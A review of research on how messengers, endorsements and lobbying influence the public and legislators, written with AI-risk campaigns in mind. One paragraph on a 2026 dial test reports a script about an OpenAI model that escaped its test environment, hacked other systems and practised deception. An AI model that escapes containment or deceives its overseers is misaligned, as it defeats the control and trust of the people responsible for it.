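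The researchers also attached an outside authority to some messages at random, for example the Ministry of Health's account or a link to a source. This reduced retweets by 27%, though the statistical evidence for the drop is only moderate. Alatas and colleagues suggest that people share things partly to show that they can recognise good information, and that sharing a message with an official source doesn't show this because the message is obviously reliable. They accept that other explanations are possible. The result concerns sharing rather than belief. A parliamentarian in a private briefing isn't deciding what to share with followers, so the result gives an adviser little reason to leave out her sources.

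To study belief, the researchers telephoned 2,441 Twitter users after half of the celebrities had posted their messages. Seeing about 15 more campaign tweets made respondents 21% more likely to recognise the campaign's slogan, though fewer than 8% of all respondents recognised it. It also made them about 4% more likely to know that Indonesia produces its own vaccines, which matters to Muslims who want to be sure a vaccine is halal, but did not improve their knowledge of three other facts. They were more likely to report that neighbours, friends and relatives had recently been vaccinated. The survey found no change in respondents' own vaccination decisions, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

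So the campaign had clearer effects on attention than on knowledge, and no detectable effect on what respondents did themselves. This matches the drop-off that the theory predicted. But the telephone survey compared people who had seen more of the campaign with people who had seen less, so it doesn't show whether they would have learned just as much from the same tweets by unknown people.

### What an endorsement costs the endorser

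Using a reputation to persuade people can also weaken it. Before the 2020 American election, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect of this endorsement on 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half read a summary of the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups also read that *Nature* is one of the world's most prestigious journals.

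Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those in the control group did. They rated it 0.85 standard deviations lower on how well informed it was and 0.63 lower on impartiality. Zhang then offered all participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. About 23% of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those in the control group. The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, though by much less. It raised Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* only slightly.

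The endorsement reduced *Nature*'s credibility with the people the journal most needed to persuade. Zhang also found little evidence that it changed anyone's view of which candidate would handle the pandemic better or make better use of science, although those were the subjects of the endorsement.

The result seems to conflict with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues (2017). Zhang describes it as finding that when scientists advocated climate policies, they did little or no damage to their own credibility or that of scientists in general. The results could differ because Kotcher and colleagues studied support for policies, whereas *Nature* supported a candidate. A scientist who studies emissions and asks the government to reduce them is drawing a conclusion from her own field, but a journal that backs a candidate gives the other candidate's supporters a reason to doubt its impartiality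 on everything else.

Surprise probably matters as well. Zhang asked participants beforehand how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who had thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that it had. A Trump supporter who already thought *Nature* was partisan would have learned little from the endorsement. Many Americans may likewise assume that climate scientists want climate policies, in which case hearing one say so would hardly change their opinion of her. Scientists can seem political without endorsing a candidate, however. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that scientists' communication about such risks affects what people think of their politics and their credibility.

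For AI scientists, this suggests that asking for a safety law is less risky than backing a party that promises one. The public mostly doesn't associate them with a party yet, so they have more to lose than climate scientists if that changes. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked large samples of Americans to rate scientists on a five-point scale for qualities such as credibility and lack of bias. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023. For AI scientists the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025.

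### Public trust in AI scientists

Liberals and conservatives may agree about AI scientists partly because neither group thinks very highly of them. In the same surveys, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran between 2023 and 2025, AI scientists got lower overall ratings than climate scientists or scientists in general. In 2025 they scored fairly well on competence (3.65, compared with 3.91 for scientists in general) but much worse on trustworthiness (2.97, compared with 3.56). Their lowest score, 2.33, was on a question about whether their work has unintended consequences.

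This is the same split between competence and honesty that García Martínez found among parliamentarians who suspected the chief executives of hype. The public may still take a warning from an AI scientist seriously. "AI scientists" could mean people who build commercial products or people who criticise those products, and someone who thinks AI research has dangerous side effects may be glad to hear a researcher admit it. Walter and colleagues compared the standing of different fields but didn't vary who delivered a message, so their surveys don't show how much an AI scientist's name would add to one.

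An experiment on AI and the environment did vary the messenger. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text from either a scientist or a news outlet, saying either that AI saves energy or that it uses a great deal of it. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

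| Text | Change in rating when a scientist delivered it | Change when a news outlet delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of the text made a large difference, while the messenger made almost none. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, whether people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. With so many outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance. They also cite an earlier study of household heating, in which the content of the message had a substantial effect and the messenger had none.

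The experiment was not a strong test of expertise, though. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so readers may have credited it with the scientists' authority. Readers also didn't know the scientist, whereas Huber's reviewers knew Smith's work. This unfamiliarity may limit how much any scientist's name can influence the general public, because Americans have trouble naming a single living scientist, according to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*. Most of them would need to be told who Hinton is, as García Martínez tells parliamentarians.

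### Tests of warnings about AI catastrophe

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a test of named messengers on catastrophic risk, a very different topic from AI's environmental effects. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious, a research firm, held separate groups for liberal and conservative men and women. In July 2026, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

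In August, Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked into other systems and practised deception. Engagious says this had a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. A real example may well persuade people better than a famous name does, but the two rounds don't establish this, because Engagious changed several parts of the script between them and published neither scores nor the number of participants. The July groups never heard the same warning without the names, so we can't tell how much the names added, even for liberals.

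The three executives were also a poor choice for testing expertise because they profit from AI, and the likelihood ratio for such a person in the previous section was only 1.5. A Nobel laureate with no company might have persuaded conservatives more effectively. Participants in July supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for some policies may not need to change anyone's belief about extinction.

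The other two studies didn't vary the source. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages, three for each of six kinds of AI risk, in a survey of 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

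Because this method forces people to choose, it ranks the messages but doesn't measure how persuasive any of them is. A message about extinction could come last and still persuade some people to write to their representative. It could also do better when somebody the audience trusts delivers it, which the survey did not test. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement and other prominent warnings. The famous names on that statement therefore probably didn't persuade the general public, though this evidence is weak.

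Hearing a live speaker seems to have changed the views of at least some people at Harvard. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk Soares gave there in March 2026. After the talk, Kestin, a Harvard physicist, presented counterarguments to Soares, and the audience asked questions. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%.

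The median exaggerates the change, because respondents chose from seven broad ranges and the middle answer moved up by one. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate. None of the 10 who called themselves experts did, and two lowered theirs. This is roughly what Bayes' rule would predict if the experts had already heard the arguments and taken them into account.

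The Harvard survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of Soares's manner or of answering the same question twice in one evening. Some people may have raised their answers out of politeness to the speaker, who is also an author of the study, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. The audience was also unusual, because 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A better test would give the same talk to two randomly chosen halves of an audience, introduce the speaker as a famous scientist to one half and as a graduate student to the other, and ask again a month later.

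### Who took part

The people in these studies were academics, small donors to charity, Twitter users, survey panellists and people who go to book talks, and almost none were ministers or billionaires. A minister could respond more strongly to a famous name, because she has less time than a journal reviewer to check what a visitor tells her, or less strongly, because she meets famous people every week and has staff who can find out whether this one knows anything about AI. Huber's results with reviewers suggest that even expert staff may be swayed.

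Extrapolating to billionaires is even harder. The people who gave after seeing the Gates Foundation's name in TechnoServe's letters relied on its judgement for gifts of about 40 dollars each, while somebody considering a gift of ten million can pay for their own research or ask Gates directly. None of the experiments here involved gifts like the large ones that AI-risk groups have received. Legislators and their staff are easier to study, and in one field experiment a legislative staffer outperformed a lobbyist.

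## Field experiments on reaching and persuading officials

Campaign groups regularly ask legislators for meetings, so researchers can build a randomised comparison into requests a group would have sent anyway. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, did this with CREDO Action, a liberal American group with about 3.5 million members. In the summer of 2013, the group wanted members of the House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. Cosponsors publicly add their names to a bill, usually before it comes to a vote.

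The experiment covered 191 representatives, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district the group found about a dozen of its own members who had given money to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting. It then emailed the scheduler in each representative's office. In emails to 64 randomly chosen offices, the group described these visitors as "active political donors". In emails to the other 127, it described them as "concerned constituents". Apart from a few such words, the emails were identical, and CREDO's staff answered follow-up questions from a prepared script so that they couldn't favour either set of offices.

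| Most senior person the visitors met | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior person, including the legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether the visitors got a meeting but a large effect on whom they met. A representative or chief of staff met 8 of the 64 groups described as donors and 3 of the 127 described as constituents, so the donor groups were about five times as likely to meet someone that senior. A gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, but with so few meetings the true ratio could be a good deal smaller or larger.

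It isn't obvious why the word worked. The email didn't name the visitors or say that they had given to this particular representative. The office may have hoped for a donation, or wanted to keep the visitors from giving to an opponent. It may also have taken past donations as a sign that the visitors shared the representative's politics or knew the subject, which would be closer to an effect of reputation. In an article for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman point out that none of the visitors used the last name Koch or Soros, and they expect big donors to get a hearing far more easily. That is plausible, but they didn't test any famous names, and a Nobel laureate who wants to talk about AI has no campaign money to offer.

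The better meetings had no visible effect on the bill either. Only nine representatives cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. Several offices cosponsored without answering the email, so Kalla and Broockman think many of the nine would have cosponsored anyway. With so few cosponsors, the study could not distinguish meetings that had no effect from meetings that had a large one. Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *More than Mere Access* that it remains unclear how donors turn access into influence because researchers can't observe what visitors and legislators say to each other.

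Donors do not always have this advantage. In May 2019, council members in 1,392 municipalities across five American states received an email asking for copies of all the emails they had received in the past week. The sender claimed to be either a frequent voter or a frequent political donor. Donors were about one percentage point less likely to get a reply, a difference easily explained by chance. Citing the state's open-records law and its deadline, and mentioning a lawyer, raised the reply rate by 9 percentage points.

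The two results are easy to reconcile. A municipality generally has a legal duty to answer a records request, and its staff usually do the work, whereas a chief of staff has no legal duty to meet a campaign group and can't see everyone who asks. An attractive label probably helps most when someone has to choose between visitors. That would also fit with a well-known name mainly making a scheduler's choice easier.

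### Lobbyists who already had access

In the next set of experiments, reported in *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists who already had access to legislators. The experiments took place in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The lobbyists knew the legislators personally and were lobbying for real bills or budget items that they wanted to pass. In each of four experiments, a randomly chosen group of legislators received the lobbyist's research.

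The first experiment took place in a southeastern state whose legislators have low pay and few staff. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran and former intern at the legislature who raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He was assigned to brief 24 legislators in their offices, each on four bills drawn at random from 16 that would help veterans, and he saw 22 of them. The 24 legislators later cosponsored 13.5% of the bills assigned for their briefings, compared with 16.3% among pairs of legislators and bills with no briefing. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimate his effect on cosponsorship at −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, so an effect much above 3 points is unlikely.

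The other three experiments took place in a northeastern state with a well-paid, full-time legislature. In two of them, a private college's lobbyist emailed more than 200 legislators about student aid and building grants and asked them to tweet their support. Some also received a one-page research report, which claimed, for example, that the grants had helped create 10,000 jobs. Between 1% and 4% of legislators tweeted support for a given programme. Those who received the report did so slightly less often, though the difference could be due to chance. Legislators who received it in both years were no more supportive than those who never did.

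In the last experiment, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed about half of 196 legislators. None of the legislators tweeted, whether or not he had emailed them.

These three results are weaker evidence against lobbying than the first. Legislators ignore many emails, and when almost none of them do what a lobbyist asks, it's hard to learn from an experiment what would make them do it. In the first two email experiments, the lobbyist contacted every legislator, so the comparison only tests whether adding a research report to the request helped. Dozens of colleges were already visiting legislators about student aid when the association's president wrote, so one more message could add little.

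The lobbyists also kept the most powerful people out of the experiments. The college's lobbyist excluded party leaders because he had to contact them whatever the coin toss decided, and the last experiment left out leaders of the chambers and of key committees. If lobbyists have most of their influence on the few people who control the agenda, experiments like these will miss that influence, because lobbyists won't let chance decide whether they talk to those people.

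### The same briefing from a member of staff

In the first experiment, a second person also gave briefings. He worked for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, and gave the same information as the advocate to a different set of randomly chosen legislators. They cosponsored 26.7% of the bills on which he was assigned to brief them, compared with 16.3% for unbriefed pairs.

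Most of the gap comes from chance. Two of the 16 bills were popular with legislators who had not been briefed, and these two came up unusually often among the staffer's briefings. As a hypothetical example, suppose briefings have no effect, and legislators cosponsor popular bills 70% of the time and other bills 10% of the time. If popular bills make up 10% of the unbriefed pairs and 20% of the briefed pairs, the cosponsorship rate will be 16% for the unbriefed pairs and 22% for the briefed pairs. The briefings will then seem to have raised cosponsorship by 6 percentage points.

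Camp and colleagues fixed this problem by comparing briefed and unbriefed legislators on the same bill and then averaging across bills. The staffer's effect shrank to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about −2 to +10 points.

Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can influence legislators, but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist. This experiment alone can't establish that, because the adjusted estimates for the staffer and the advocate differ by only about 5 points, a gap that chance could produce. Better evidence comes from similar briefings that the same staffer gave in the same legislature the year before. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that those briefings made legislators about 60% more likely to support a bill.

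His dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), describes the experiment in more detail. The staffer asked 76 legislators for a meeting, and all of them agreed. He briefed each on four of 16 veterans' bills, using a one-page report on the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. One bill would have helped students on military officer training courses keep their scholarships, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. He told legislators that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the rest. The adjusted difference is 5.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

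The combined results from both years indicate that the staffer's briefings probably did work, and make it more likely that he did better than the advocate. The effect was still small. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that each legislator got about 15 minutes of discussion on four bills, and that talking to 20 legislators persuaded one to cosponsor a bill.

One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error that provoked opposition from powerful lobbyists, and the staffer's briefings covered it critically. Of the legislators who hadn't heard about it, 93% voted for the bill. Support was 17 points lower among those who had. The sponsor had corrected the error by then, so some of the reluctant legislators may have been acting on old information. This is weak evidence, because Zelizer picked out the bill after the event and the comparison covers only 76 legislators. But it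 suggests that legislators were listening to what the staffer told them, rather than signing whatever he brought to their attention.

It may also help explain why they trusted him. By the theory above about interested warnings, an advocate who will praise every veterans' bill tells his listener little by praising this one, while a staffer who sometimes points out flaws tells him more when he finds none. But the staffer and the advocate differed in other ways too. Only one man filled each role, and the staffer may simply have been better at explaining bills.

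The effects of the briefings also seem to have spread from one legislator to another. Most legislators in this state share an office suite with a colleague, often a friend from a neighbouring district. In a second round of briefings, Zelizer looked for changes among legislators whose officemates had met the staffer. He concludes that cues from colleagues determine far more of a legislator's positions than earlier studies had suggested. This gives some support to ControlAI's hope that each supporter makes the next one easier to win, at least among colleagues who know and like each other.

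### Restaurants and constituents' calls

Another experiment varied where the lobbyist spoke. Christian Grose and three colleagues, one of them a partner at a lobbying company, report it in *Social Lobbying* (2022). A lobbying firm randomly divided all the members of the California legislature into three groups. It invited the first group to meet its lobbyist in the legislators' offices, invited the second to meet in a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. Sometimes a staff member came instead of the legislator. The lobbyist made the same request in both places, asking that the legislator support a state policy and say so on social media.

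The office meetings did no better than no contact, but the restaurant meetings increased legislators' public support. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' article for a general audience in Good Authority, puts the increase at more than 25 percentage points. Camp and colleagues, citing the same experiment, put it at 12, which is still a lot for a change of venue. The larger figure may cover only legislators who came to a restaurant, and the smaller one everyone the lobbyist invited.

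Grose and colleagues suggest that people are more receptive when they are relaxed and uninterrupted, and that giving up time outside the office shows that both sides take the matter seriously. The experiment can't separate these explanations from each other or from the legislator's wish to be polite to someone she has just had dinner with. A legislator can write a supportive post in a minute without changing her mind about anything, though the college's lobbyist in Camp's experiments said that such tweets would be a big win for him because they help to build a coalition. Meeting at a restaurant had the most effect on legislators who already leaned towards the interest group's position and the least on those who were far from it.

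Camp and colleagues report an experiment by Yan (2020) in which a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. Yan found some evidence that calls from constituents persuaded them.

*Call Your Legislator* describes an earlier experiment in Michigan, where constituents' calls about an anti-bullying bill had a stronger effect on legislators' votes. A consulting firm telephoned constituents of randomly chosen state legislators, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm then connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. LSE's *constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015), a summary for general readers, reports that targeted legislators were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote.

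Most of these callers had probably known about the bill for a minute or two, and they had no expertise to offer. The legislator learned that some voters cared enough to call her, which is political information rather than evidence about bullying. If AI-risk groups could arrange such calls, legislators might vote differently without having formed any view of the risk. That would suit a group that wants a particular law, but it would be less useful to one that wants legislators to understand the subject, since legislators will face questions about AI that no bill has yet raised.

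Research on its own can sometimes change what officials do, in settings very different from a state capitol. Crowley and colleagues (2021) matched researchers with congressional offices, and the contact affected how legislators used research in the bills they wrote. Hjort and colleagues (2021) showed Brazilian mayors research on a policy that was simple to carry out, which made them more likely to adopt it. Unlike legislators, who need their colleagues' votes, mayors can act on such advice themselves.

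### How far each kind of contact got

The table sets out the main experiments by the furthest stage of influence that the researchers measured.

| Experiment | Who made contact | Stage measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman | Campaign group's members, labelled as donors or constituents | Access | Donors met more senior people |
| Camp and colleagues, first experiment | Citizen advocate, in person | Public statement (cosponsorship) | No effect |
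| Camp and colleagues, first experiment | Caucus staffer, in person | Public statement (cosponsorship) | About +4 points, possibly chance |
| Zelizer | Caucus staffer, in person | Public statement (cosponsorship) | About +5 points |
| Camp and colleagues, later experiments | College lobbyists, mostly by email | Public statement (tweets) | No effect |
| *Social Lobbying* | Lobbyist, in an office | Public statement (social media) | No effect |
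| *Social Lobbying* | Lobbyist, in a restaurant | Public statement (social media) | +12 or more than +25 points |
| *Call Your Legislator* | Constituents, by telephone | Decision (final vote) | +11 to 12 points |

In these experiments, meeting legislators was neither sufficient nor necessary to persuade them. The veterans' advocate met with 22 of his 24 legislators (92%) and apparently persuaded none of them, while constituents in Michigan changed votes without a meeting. The number of legislators a group has briefed therefore doesn't measure how many it has persuaded.

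The theory of famous names predicted large effects on access, smaller ones on belief and the smallest on decisions. These experiments fit that order only loosely, because the constituents' calls affected a final vote more than the staffer's briefings affected cosponsorship. But the theory concerned how a name affects someone weighing evidence, while a voter's call appeals to a legislator's concern about keeping her seat. Different kinds of contact apparently help at different stages, so an approach that gets advocates a meeting may not help them win a vote.

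These experiments measured who came to meetings, what legislators signed or posted, and how they voted, but not what anyone believed. Zelizer did not ask his legislators what they thought before and after the briefings, but he reasonably infers that they learned something. If briefings had only made legislators aware that a bill existed, they should have mattered less for bills that reached the floor, which everybody would have heard of anyway. The effect was about the same for those bills as for the others. If the staffer had simply prompted existing supporters to sign, the effect would also have been larger among legislators with a long record of supporting veterans' bills, but it was not.

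### From veterans' bills to AI risk

Zelizer doubts that his results apply to highly salient issues, and writes that a one-page report probably won't change a US senator's position on Obamacare. His 16 bills were about veterans, whom few politicians want to oppose. Only six reached the floor, and only the one with the drafting error got any votes against it. Most of the other ten failed because of their cost.

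A law restricting the most powerful AI systems would meet organised opposition, and a legislator would hear from many people besides the visitor. Camp and colleagues argue that so many things are supposed to sway legislators, including lobbyists, party managers, the press and constituents, that they can't all have large and independent effects. Any one visitor should therefore expect to achieve less on an issue that many others are trying to influence.

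AI risk also differs from veterans' affairs in how easily a legislator can check what she is told. She could look up the scholarship rules to see whether the staffer had described them correctly, but she can't check a prediction about machines that don't yet exist, so she has to rely more on whoever is making it. That could make a trusted messenger more valuable on AI than on scholarships. It could equally mean that fifteen minutes isn't enough to persuade her at all, however good the messenger is.

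The effect of Zelizer's briefings also depended on how often legislators had already cosponsored the sponsor's bills. The briefings had little effect on those who seldom had, but raised cosponsorship from about 5% to 11% among those with an average record, and by more among the sponsor's usual allies. Like the restaurant meetings, they mainly turned people who were already inclined to agree into public supporters. On a subject with settled party lines, such a campaign soon runs out of these people. Legislators have had less time to take sides on AI, so a larger share of them may still be open to persuasion, and early briefings may have more effect than later ones.

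Some observational evidence also favours acting early. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) studied interest group endorsements in the letters members of Congress send to ask colleagues to support a bill. Endorsements from well-connected groups helped to attract cosponsors early on, when members knew little about the bill. Later these groups carried less direct weight, and bills with more supporting organisations and cosponsors were more likely to pass. However, well-connected groups may pick bills that would have done well anyway. If the pattern is causal, a few respected names are most useful when a bill is new, and a long and varied list of supporters becomes more useful as the vote approaches. Camp's experiments all came late by this standard, because the bills and budget items were already moving through the legislature.

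The staffer's success is hard to copy because he worked in the building, served legislators from both parties and had no position on the bills. A campaigner who believes that AI could kill everyone can't honestly present herself as neutral, and neither can a laureate who has signed a public warning. The campaigner could, however, give her evidence to the people whom legislators already consult, such as committee staff and parliamentary researchers, and let them decide what to pass on. The drawback is that they may also pass on her opponents' evidence or point out a flaw in hers.

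The messengers in these experiments were unknown or, like the advocate with his local television show, only slightly famous. To find out what a great scientist's name adds, a campaign group could mention a laureate in a randomly chosen half of its meeting requests. It could also randomly assign legislators to be briefed by either the laureate or a well-prepared employee.

The first of these tests would need far fewer legislators than one that tracked support for a bill. A group would have to contact about 100 offices under each label to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an advantage as large as the one donors had in reaching representatives and chiefs of staff. It would need more than 500 legislators in each half of the experiment to have the same chance of detecting an effect the size of Zelizer's on a single bill, and the British House of Commons has only 650 members. Zelizer avoided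 this problem by spreading his briefings over 16 similar bills, which a campaign with one AI bill can't do. Even with careful randomisation, such a campaign would find it much easier to learn whether a famous name gets meetings than whether it changes support for the bill.

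## Lobbying records on the value of connections and money

Experiments on officials tend to have small stakes because few groups will let chance decide whether they lobby on something that matters to them. Lobbying records also cover high-stakes fights, such as a drug company opposing a price cap. Since the 1990s, American law has required lobbyists to disclose their clients, subjects and fees, so researchers can follow thousands of lobbyists over a decade or more.

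Organised interests spent $3.5 billion lobbying the federal government in 2012, about five times their yearly spending on elections, according to de Figueiredo and Richter's *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (2013). Corporations and trade associations account for more than 84% of federal lobbying money, and membership groups devoted to an issue or ideology account for 2%.

Lobbying records are much worse than experiments at showing what caused what, mainly because groups choose whom to lobby. De Figueiredo and Richter describe a growing consensus that groups approach allies and waverers and leave committed opponents alone, so many of the legislators they lobby would have supported them anyway. American disclosure forms don't name the legislators a lobbyist contacted, so researchers have to rely on surveys or inference.

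Lobbying records can also understate influence. Companies lobby hardest when the stakes are high, and so do their opponents. If an industry spends heavily against a tax and Congress passes a milder version, the records show a large effort followed by a defeat, even though the lobbying may have saved the industry a lot of money.

### What clients pay for

When a senator leaves office, former aides who have become lobbyists lose that connection but keep their knowledge. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) uses these departures to separate the value of connections from the value of knowledge. Between 1998 and 2008, American lobbyists who had worked for a departing senator lost 24% of the revenue they generated, compared with similar lobbyists whose former bosses stayed. For a typical former aide, the loss was about $182,000 a year in contracts.

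The timing supports their explanation. Revenue was steady until the senator left, fell within the next six months, and was still about 20% lower three years later. The loss also depended on the senator's power. Lobbyists lost 36% of their revenue if their former boss sat on the Finance Committee and 31% if he sat on Appropriations, but had no detectable loss if he sat on neither. The Senate results rest on only 88 lobbyists, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

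Lobbyists also change subjects to stay with politicians they know. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) counts a lobbyist as connected to a politician if she had given money to his campaign. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, connected lobbyists were more likely than others to start working on defence. The overlap between the politician's new subjects and the lobbyist's was 17% to 77% higher for connected pairs, depending on the method of comparison.

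A lobbyist who has earned a politician's trust on hospitals seems to keep some of it when the subject changes to fighter jets. But lobbying records show only which subjects she works on, so the politician may be giving her a hearing without believing her more readily than he would a stranger. Bertrand and colleagues did not find lobbyists following politicians of the opposite party to new subjects.

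Expertise seems to help more across party lines. Among lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26% of specialists came from the other party, compared with about 17% of those without a speciality. Bertrand and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that politicians seek information from experts who don't share their bias. An AI researcher may therefore be a better choice than a party insider to meet a sceptical legislator, though these specialists were professional lobbyists rather than scientists.

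A lobbying contract cost 8% to 10% more if the team included someone connected to a relevant politician, but only 3% to 5% more if it included a specialist in the subject. Specialists' fees didn't rise when Congress became more active on their subject, because lobbyists from outside the specialty took on some of the work.

These fees measure what clients will pay, which may have little to do with whether policy changed. Specialists may charge less simply because there are more of them. Clients may also be paying for early news of a bill, or may overestimate what a former aide can do. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that clients got anything in return.

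A lobbyist may be worth the fee to a client and still not change policy. Suppose two companies want opposite decisions on a rule worth $10 million to each, and each has an even chance of winning. A connected lobbyist raises a client's chance by 10 percentage points, so either company would pay up to $1 million for one. If both hire one, their chances return to 50%, but both keep paying high fees because a company that dropped its lobbyist would fall to 40%.

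An AI-risk group could still reasonably hire a senator's former aide. She might get the group a meeting that a famous scientist couldn't, because the senator knows her. But she may lose that advantage at the next election, whereas a scientist's reputation doesn't depend on who holds the seat.

### Who gets the policy they want

To find out whether lobbying changes policy, researchers have to follow issues rather than lobbyists. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues randomly chose 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed people on the various sides, and followed each issue for four years. Policy had not changed on about six in ten of the issues by the end.

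Money predicted success only weakly in Baumgartner and colleagues' study. One reason is that each side usually included both rich and poor groups, so a corporation might be allied with a small charity against another corporation. They also argue that existing policy reflects earlier victories by the powerful. A wealthy industry may look ineffective because it got most of what it wanted years ago and now only has to defend it.

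An invented example illustrates the defender's advantage. Suppose a bill must clear five stages, such as committees and floor votes, with an 80% chance at each, so its overall chance is about 33%. An opponent who cuts the chance at one stage to 40% halves the overall chance to about 16%, while a supporter who makes one stage certain raises it only to about 41%.

The US states of Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin publish the positions that interest groups take on each bill, which few legislatures do. Butler and Miller (2022) used these records in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* and found that lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when groups lobbied against them. Lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but it did not seem to win committee votes.

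This may help explain why Camp and colleagues, whose later experiments left out party leaders, found so little effect. But Butler and Miller describe a correlation, and groups may oppose bills that are already likely to fail because they can claim an easy victory.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined whose opinions policy follows by comparing responses to 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies with what the federal government then did. The views of the average citizen had almost no relationship with the outcome after controlling for the views of affluent Americans and the positions of interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of changes that one in five affluent Americans favoured and about 45% of those that four in five favoured, so even strong support among the affluent failed to produce a change more than half the time.

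Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, affluent Americans got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%.

Gilens and Page replied that people who get what they want only because the rich agree with them don't have influence. Counting wins also treats a proposal that divides the rich and the middle class by 2 percentage points the same as one that divides them by 30. In Gilens's earlier work, policy followed the affluent and not the middle class when their views were at least 10 points apart. Their distinction between agreement and influence is convincing, but there are too few disputed cases to be sure how large the rich's advantage is.

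An AI-risk group can learn little from this about the value of persuading one billionaire. "Affluent" here means roughly the top tenth by income, and most of those people never meet a senator. Policy could follow their views because they donate to campaigns, or because politicians mostly come from the same class and share its opinions.

### AI lobbying in Brussels and Washington

The most widely repeated count of meetings about AI comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on the European Union. It counted 97 such meetings held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The group published its count that November, so the figures leave out the last weeks of the year.

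Industry therefore had seven meetings for every one that civil society had. The British count of ministerial meetings described earlier was even more lopsided. But these counts measure only access, and "industry" covers companies that wanted different things from the law. A small firm that builds on another company's model may well want stricter rules for that company. The Commission also needs to ask companies how a rule would work, whether or not it agrees with them.

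Corporate Europe Observatory has since published broader figures with LobbyControl, a similar German group. In October 2025 they estimated that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers every subject from copyright to competition law, so it doesn't show how much went to lobbying on AI.

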